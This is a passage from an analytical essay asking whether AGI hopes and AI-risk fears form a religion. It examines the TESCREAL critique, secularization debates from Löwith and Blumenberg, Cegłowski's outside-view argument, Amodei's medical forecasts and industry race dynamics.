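Torres calls the quarrel between people who want to stop AGI and people who want it sooner a "clash of eschatologies" within one faith. On this account, the so-called doomers and the accelerationists both want a civilisation of posthumans spread across the galaxies, but they disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Torres also includes effective accelerationism (e/acc) in the TESCREAL bundle, although it has no letter in the acronym and arose partly to mock the caution of effective altruists. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, covers the same ideologies in his book *Tech Agnostic* (2024) and considers them more influential than most religions. He likens the dispute to skirmishes between denominations, each so confident in its view of AI that the view "justifies almost anything".

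The two sides also accuse each other of being religious. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Leading AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, condemned the attack. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen nevertheless blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", although he had once called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.

Brennan grants that the camps share many premises but denies that these make a single creed. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should settle the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would likewise be struck by how much Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as letting citizens choose their leaders. But some effective altruists accept the case for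 worrying about AI and reject transhumanism, while Torres writes as if anyone who held one of the seven views held them all.

Brennan's 2026 remarks to Religion News Service are harder to interpret. Brennan says that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates expect either extinction or immortality and almost limitless wealth. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that both men expect a very strange future. Yet Brennan also compares the two camps to rival kinds of Lutheran, and describes parties where half the guests think the other half is driving humanity extinct.

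A shared hope does not make two groups sects of one faith. Two surgeons can both want a patient to live and still disagree, on medical grounds, about whether an operation will kill him. Many doomers and accelerationists also share mailing lists, mentors and funders, so "family dispute" is a fair description. "One faith" would require them to hold their hope regardless of the evidence, and Yudkowsky's reversal on whether a superintelligence would be kind counts against that.

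Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan argues that if longtermists knew of no greater danger, they should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. They work on AI instead because they think it is more dangerous, and a longtermist who came to share Torres's view of AI would go back to worrying about the climate.

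This explains a good deal about priorities, but Brennan departs from it near the end of the same essay, writing that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like, which is a question of values. Torres and Brennan also disagree about what counts as survival, which no forecast about AI can settle. Torres holds that even the best outcome of the AGI race would eliminate our species, because posthumans would replace it. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky is one of the most "anti-death" people they have met, and evidently thinks that an upload with Brennan's memories and personality would still be Brennan. Torres's description fits e/acc better than it fits Yudkowsky, since an early e/acc website disclaimed any "affinity for biological humans".

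### The authority of the prophet

People have a reason to obey someone who knows what is going to happen to humanity. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, published in Noema in December 2025, describes how AI companies profit from this. In his account, the head of a company announces that a machine able to save or destroy humanity is coming whatever anyone does. It then seems best for responsible people to build it first, and those who talk most about the danger look like the responsible ones. Regulating how warehouses track their workers begins to seem trivial, and public debate too slow. The usual forecast of five to twenty years helps the companies because it is close enough to justify spending now but distant enough to put off accountability. The money then draws researchers away from other kinds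 of AI, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

Gebru and Torres similarly argue that a company that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products and gathers power.

The charge fits Altman, who is building the technology he warns about, but it fits Yudkowsky poorly, because he asks governments to ban the work, and a ban would leave nobody as guardian. O'Sullivan wants developers to prove their systems safe before release, and he wants international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction want the same things. His other proposals, such as citizens' assemblies with real authority over facial recognition, are more distinctive.

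O'Sullivan's evidence that prophecy has captured governments is mixed. The British taskforce on frontier AI, now part of the AI Security Institute, concentrated on extreme risks, and some of its members had links to effective altruism. But his American example is President Biden's executive order on AI, which placed its strictest duties on the largest models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. O'Sullivan also recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but had to take him back within days because Microsoft and the staff sided with him. He concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way when it interferes with profit. If so, such talk gives people much less power than money does. Torres, by contrast, thinks that many of the leaders believe what they preach.

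O'Sullivan adds that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. Recent progress has made that record a weak reason to doubt current forecasts, and the charge about power could hold even if the forecasts are right. A virologist who correctly predicts an epidemic also gains authority, sometimes enough to close schools. People accept this when others can check the prediction and the virologist does not own the company that makes the vaccine. By that standard, the heads of AI companies have a conflict of interest whether or not their forecasts are right.

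Torres also worries that believers in a future paradise will sacrifice living people to reach it. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital people. If we simply count lives, even a tiny increase in the chance that they will exist outweighs the interests of everyone alive today. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to form a viable population, since that would leave "a chance of reaching the stars someday".

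Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements treat such calculations as paradoxes to solve and that few people act on them. The large funders split their money between present and future people. The treaty Yudkowsky wants, with military strikes as a last resort, involves the kind of calculation governments have made about nuclear weapons since 1945. Brennan adds that Torres has called for slowing or halting all technological innovation, which would also demand large sacrifices from people who need ventilators or cheap medicine. The reply is convincing about what most effective altruists do, but less convincing about Yudkowsky's answer, which concerned real deaths.

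### What is left of the bundle

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, attacked the TESCREAL critique from the political left in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), published before the *First Monday* paper. They argue that the critique gets the history wrong and condemns people by association, and that the left has its own futurism to defend. In 2025 they discussed what is wrong with the acronym, and what could replace "bourgeois futurism", on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?*

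The history partly supports them. In 1929 the British physicist J. D. Bernal, a communist, imagined people exchanging their bodies for machines and moving into space. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who also became a communist, had published similar speculations a few years earlier. But the socialist lineage also includes eugenics. In 1939 Haldane and Huxley signed a manifesto in which geneticists hoped to improve human heredity but insisted that nobody could compare people's genetic worth until everyone lived in roughly equal conditions. Eugenics had supporters on the left as well as the right, so a link to it is weaker evidence of a person's politics than Gebru and Torres suggest.

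Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out the parts of AI's history that do not fit it. He added that few scholars have engaged with it seriously because its authors use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the framework is still new, that more people are using it, and that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder". Torres also said that people have good reason to be upset about a movement this powerful and often racist.

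None of that deals with the missing strands, which are important. The researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 already hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence, three decades before the first Extropians. O'Sullivan's own history of superintelligence starts with Cold War strategists and mathematicians such as John von Neumann. Torres nevertheless writes, in the summary of the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, that the AGI race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". The documents support the narrower claim that people from these movements helped to found, fund and inspire several of the companies now in the race.

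The claim that TESCREAL is a single worldview is harder to defend, partly because Torres and Gebru have described it inconsistently. In the Truthdig article, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone with links to more than one of the ideologies. The second definition would include an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and posts on LessWrong. In their Truthdig conversation, Gebru said that the last three ideologies (rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) need not involve transhumanism, and suggested that all seven share a utilitarian urge to maximise something. Torres replied that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian. The first four ideologies are more closely related, since Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are all versions of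 transhumanism. The link to Huxley and the promise of eternal life apply to these four, but not to the malaria donor unless that person is also a transhumanist.

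## Does the comparison explain AGI hopes or dismiss them?

Gebru and Torres could point to Julian Huxley, who belonged to both the eugenics and transhumanist movements. The claim that hopes for AGI descend from Christianity needs the same kind of evidence. Philosophers in an older dispute about the origins of the modern belief in progress worked out what such evidence would look like.

### Likeness and descent

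The German philosopher Karl Löwith, in *Meaning in History* (1949), traced that belief to the Bible. He thought the Greeks and Romans had seen history as a cycle in which cities and peoples grow and decline like living things. Jews and Christians replaced the cycle with a single line from creation to a final judgment. Voltaire, Hegel and Marx then kept the idea that history moves toward a fulfilment but removed God. In *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, Löwith explains that Voltaire put human will and reason where earlier historians had put God's providence. If Löwith is right, people who expect technology to perfect the world have inherited that conclusion from religious believers whose reasons for it they reject.

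In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983; first published in German in 1966), the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg asked for proof that the idea of progress was taken from Christianity. He used "secularization" in its old legal sense, a state's seizure of church property. To prove a seizure, one has to identify the property and show that the church rightfully owned it and that somebody took it. Blumenberg doubted that anyone could do this for the idea of progress. In Christian teaching, the end breaks into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect more of something already going on. By the time the idea of progress appeared, Christians also looked to the end with more dread than hope.

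Blumenberg traced the idea of progress to a different origin. Astronomers had noticed that their results became more accurate as their records covered longer periods, so knowledge could grow in ways no one would see in a single lifetime. Scientists who broke with Aristotle cited their later discoveries as justification. People then applied the idea to technology, society and finally history as a whole.

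Blumenberg did accept a weaker link between Christianity and the modern idea of progress. He argued that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole means, and that modern thinkers who gave up the Christian answer felt obliged to supply another. They turned the modest idea that progress is possible into a law that it is inevitable. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", because a new idea fills the place that an old one left.

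Löwith replied that bringing an otherworldly hope into this world is exactly what "secularize" means. Torbidoni (2020), in *Secularization, a valid category?*, defends him by saying that Blumenberg asked what historical events produced the idea of progress, while Löwith asked where its sense of purpose came from. But the more Löwith's thesis concerns the shape of an idea, the less it shows about who got the idea from whom.

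Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns is a good example of reoccupation, because Kurzweil turns a record of faster computers into a law about the universe. Superintelligence fits Blumenberg's argument less well. People would build it within history, but it would then act on them as a power they did not control, which is closer to the Last Judgment than to a better table of planetary positions. Blumenberg's main objection to Löwith is therefore weaker when applied to hopes for AGI than when applied to Voltaire.

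Hopes for AGI may also have ancestors other than Christianity. Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, compares the prophets of AI to the Renaissance alchemists who hoped for endless wealth and youth, and whom the emperor Rudolf II supported at ruinous expense. James Hughes, the transhumanist who later attacked the TESCREAL critique, described similar hopes outside Europe in "Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In Buddhist scriptures about Maitreya, the Buddha to come, people live for thousands of years and trees in the public squares grant wishes. If hopes for plenty and long life are this common, their presence in Silicon Valley doesn't show where they came from.

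Records of borrowing from religious thinkers can explain hopes for AGI. *Virtual Immortality*, a history of transhumanism by the scholar of religion Oliver Krüger, includes the chapter *Secular Progress and Christian Salvation History*. Krüger traces the hope for digital immortality back through Enlightenment ideas of progress, theories of evolution and the work of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who expected human minds to converge on union with God at an "Omega Point". Hughes adds that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber adopted the word "Omega" for the singularity, and that the futurist John Smart often compares his own forecast with Teilhard's. Krüger describes this borrowing without calling transhumanism a religion. That seems right, because some transhumanist writers borrowed from Christian thinkers and others may not have. Settling whether a particular writer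 did requires evidence of what he read and reused, which Geraci's parallels alone cannot provide.

Criticism of AGI hopes also has religious and political precedents. One online writer argues that Gebru and Torres unknowingly repeat an old Christian quarrel over whether human effort can bring about God's kingdom on earth, and traces their side of it to Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism. The writer cited no sources, and a reader asked whether the post was satire. The historian Nils Gilman does draw on an older critique, though that does not make him wrong about Silicon Valley. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) openly takes its title and diagnosis from Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to bring the last judgment into the present world.

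### Origin and truth

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by where it came from. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists suspected him of bringing the Creation into physics. In the 1960s, astronomers found the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, and after that his religion no longer mattered to the argument.

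The best answer to the charge is that a belief people want to hold deserves extra scrutiny. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, made this argument in a Zagreb talk, published on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He asks his audience to imagine visitors in robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone who takes the "inside view" examines their arguments and might find them irrefutable after an hour, while someone who takes the "outside view" notices the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison. Cegłowski thinks belief in superintelligence looks bad from the outside because it gives atheists a god they can build and offers them four ways to become immortal.

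Wishful thinking makes enthusiasts' belief in a technology weaker evidence that it will transform the world, but doesn't make it evidence that it won't. Suppose a group would expect a technology to transform the world nine times in ten if it really was going to, and eight times in ten if it wasn't. Their belief multiplies the odds by 9/8, so a listener who started at 50% should move only to about 53%. If the group would be wrongly enthusiastic just one time in ten, the listener should move to 90%. Discounting the group's belief completely only returns the listener to 50%, and a test result or a sound argument is just as strong whoever presents it.

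Cegłowski knew that he also needed inside arguments, and several have aged badly. He argued that great intelligence need not bring power over others, since Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier. He suggested that an AI would have to grow up among people at a human pace, perhaps for decades. He also said that the risk of AI could not be studied by experiment with the technology of 2016, but AI companies now test their own models for deception. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk to new readers in June 2026.

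Cegłowski's own closing analogy counts against the outside view. The alchemists wanted to turn base metals into gold, and he notes that physicists can now do it, though the gold comes out radioactive. A dream with a mystical history came true, but in a form that would have disappointed the alchemists.

Hughes made more careful use of the comparison. He wanted people who think about catastrophe and utopia to check themselves for four biases: too much optimism, too much pessimism, the fatalistic belief that nothing they do will matter, and the messianic belief that one person or group has a unique part to play. He stressed that strong feelings can be justified. Fear of the apocalypse was reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In the late 1990s, a partly millennial panic about computers that stored years as two digits pushed governments and companies to make repairs. Many analysts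 credit those repairs with preventing serious failures, though others dispute how much of the spending was necessary. Hughes used the history of millennialism to decide which forecasts about AI to check again, without trying to judge whether any of them was accurate.

One of his checks comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who noticed that most predictions of electronic transcendence fall within the predictor's expected lifetime. Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045, the year he would turn 97. This is a good reason to look closely at his curves, but a reader who added years to every AI forecast would have done badly. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded a careers organisation within effective altruism, scored eighteen months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records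 in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Only the company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as Kelly's observation would suggest.

Those forecasts concerned what AI can do and what customers will pay for it. The promises that look most religious, an end to death and an end to scarcity, have not been fulfilled. They also depend on further assumptions, such as that ageing can be treated and that the owners of the machines will share the output. A high score in mathematics makes the first steps toward those promises more likely but has little bearing on the last ones.

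### Amodei's medical forecast

Amodei's October 2024 essay contains both kinds of claim. He predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He argues that much of the progress comes from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that a few talented researchers make a disproportionate share of them, so millions of copies of a system more capable than those researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He expects treatments or vaccines for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a drop of at least 95% in cancer deaths, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years.

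A religious reading draws attention to the last item, the doubled lifespan. Amodei adds that people who live to 150 might reach "escape velocity", with medicine advancing fast enough for them to live as long as they want, though he warns that biology may not allow it. This is the old hope of defeating death, and if wishful thinking has affected the forecast anywhere, it is probably here. The suspicion is useful because the argument for doubling the lifespan is weaker than the rest. Amodei says it would continue the twentieth-century trend, in which life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75. But much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, and living to 150 would require slowing ageing itself.

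The religious reading doesn't show whether the rest of the forecast is right. That depends on whether a shortage of good ideas holds medicine back more than slow experiments and clinical trials do. Researchers can check the share of AI-designed drugs that pass mid-stage trials, the time from a discovery to an approved treatment, and whether cancer death rates start to fall faster than the roughly 2% a year of recent decades. But Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, and the history of failed prophecy suggests that anyone who wants to test his forecast should first agree with him on how to recognise that date. He has warned against viewing technological goals in religious terms, and fixing the start date would be good evidence that he doesn't view them that way himself.

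### The word "religion"

In *Is Everything A Religion?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complains that people have called environmentalism, capitalism, Apple and the operating system UNIX religions. He then applies the label to not stepping in front of buses, which has a commandment, a ritual (looking both ways), holy places (crosswalks) and a terrible punishment for sinners. Critics can describe any movement with famous members and a few books as having "gurus" and "scriptures" in the same way.

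Alexander admits that his joke goes too far. Environmentalism does seem more religious to him than gun control, because some people build their friendships, their taste in art and their whole outlook around it. He attributes this to community, which all lasting causes develop, and prefers the terms "movement" or "belief-based community". He thinks calling a cause a "religion" accuses it of blind faith without arguing the point. The LessWrong post *Is rationalism a religion?* contains the same complaint and describes "cult" as the stronger version.

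There is a serious case for defining religion broadly. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in 1912 that a definition requiring a god would leave out some forms of Buddhism. He defined religion as beliefs and practices about sacred things that unite people in one moral community, and saw no essential difference between Christians celebrating the life of Christ and citizens commemorating a great event in their nation's history. Geraci's broad definition also lets him ask what a belief does for the people who hold it. But if commemorating a national event counts as religion, calling the pursuit of AGI a religion tells us very little about AGI.

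The comparison is informative when it excludes some hopes for technology. Advocates of nuclear fusion also promise almost limitless energy, ask for large sums and have waited for decades, but they do not regard the body as a trap or offer to bring back the dead. Geraci's list of apocalyptic elements fits Moravec but not fusion advocates, so it describes something more specific than enthusiasm. The conference-goers who told Singler that their search for the good was not religious could be wrong under Durkheim's definition of religion and right under a narrower one, and more fieldwork would not settle which definition to use.

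People in the industry now use the label to attack their opponents. Religion News Service reports that Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult" for the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, included a photograph of Charles Manson, and wrote that the cult's preachers bore "moral and legal responsibility" for their followers' violence. Prosecutors have charged a 20-year-old man with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. He had called himself an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence, and his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Manson told his followers to kill people, whereas Yudkowsky said after the attack that "only law can prevent extinction". Andreessen could use the word "cult" to assign guilt without saying what was wrong with the argument that AI is dangerous.

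Hughes made a related point in 2008 without the insult. He warned that giving particular scientists or companies a special role in the end of the world makes violence against them more likely, and he recommended regulating whole fields of technology instead of campaigning against individuals. One attack by a man with a reported history of mental illness is weak evidence for this, but the warning is at least a prediction, and it applies equally to people who cast Altman as a saviour.

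### Faith, money and rivalry

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training advanced models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said publicly that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Gilman reports that two former colleagues supported him, speaking for themselves and not for Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising very capable AI systems, said that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed and that competition keeps them building it.

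Such a race can continue even if nobody in it hopes for paradise. Each company reasons that if its rivals continue, it would lose the market by stopping alone and hardly reduce the danger, and that if they stop, it would gain the lead by continuing. So it continues either way, although all of the companies might prefer that everyone stopped.

Gilman nevertheless concludes that the companies' heads see their missions in "literally messianic terms", and he casts Altman and Amodei as prophets. But the testimony he reports is better evidence of rivalry than of messianic belief. It is fairly credible, because Coxon gave up his job and the other two said something that could embarrass their employer. O'Sullivan would answer that talk of danger also advertises the product's power, but that motive explains an executive's speech better than it explains a resignation.

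Gilman says the people in these companies are certain that the technology is safer in their hands than in a competitor's, and faith may still play a part in that certainty. It is the messianic bias on Hughes's list, and without it a company that feared extinction would have less reason to develop the technology. But Hughes allows that some individuals do have a unique role in history. Whether Anthropic has one depends on facts, such as whether its safety research has made other companies more careful or its models have made them hurry.

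The balance of motives has probably changed over time. When Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, it had nothing to sell, so the belief that AGI was possible and enormously important explains their decision better than revenue does. By July 2026, by Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. Amazon, which has no roots in transhumanism, also builds its own models. Governments have become involved too. Farrell writes that the Biden administration staked national security on AGI being close, and a government can believe that a technology will decide the balance of power without expecting salvation from it.

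An enforceable international halt to training more powerful models would help separate these motives. Companies that build mainly because their rivals do should welcome it, since it would bind their rivals too. Companies that want revenue might resist, because their investors have paid for growth that depends on new models. People who expect AGI to abolish death would also resist, unless they thought it more likely to kill everyone. Compensating the investors would then distinguish the last two groups, because money could satisfy people who wanted revenue but not people who wanted to live forever.
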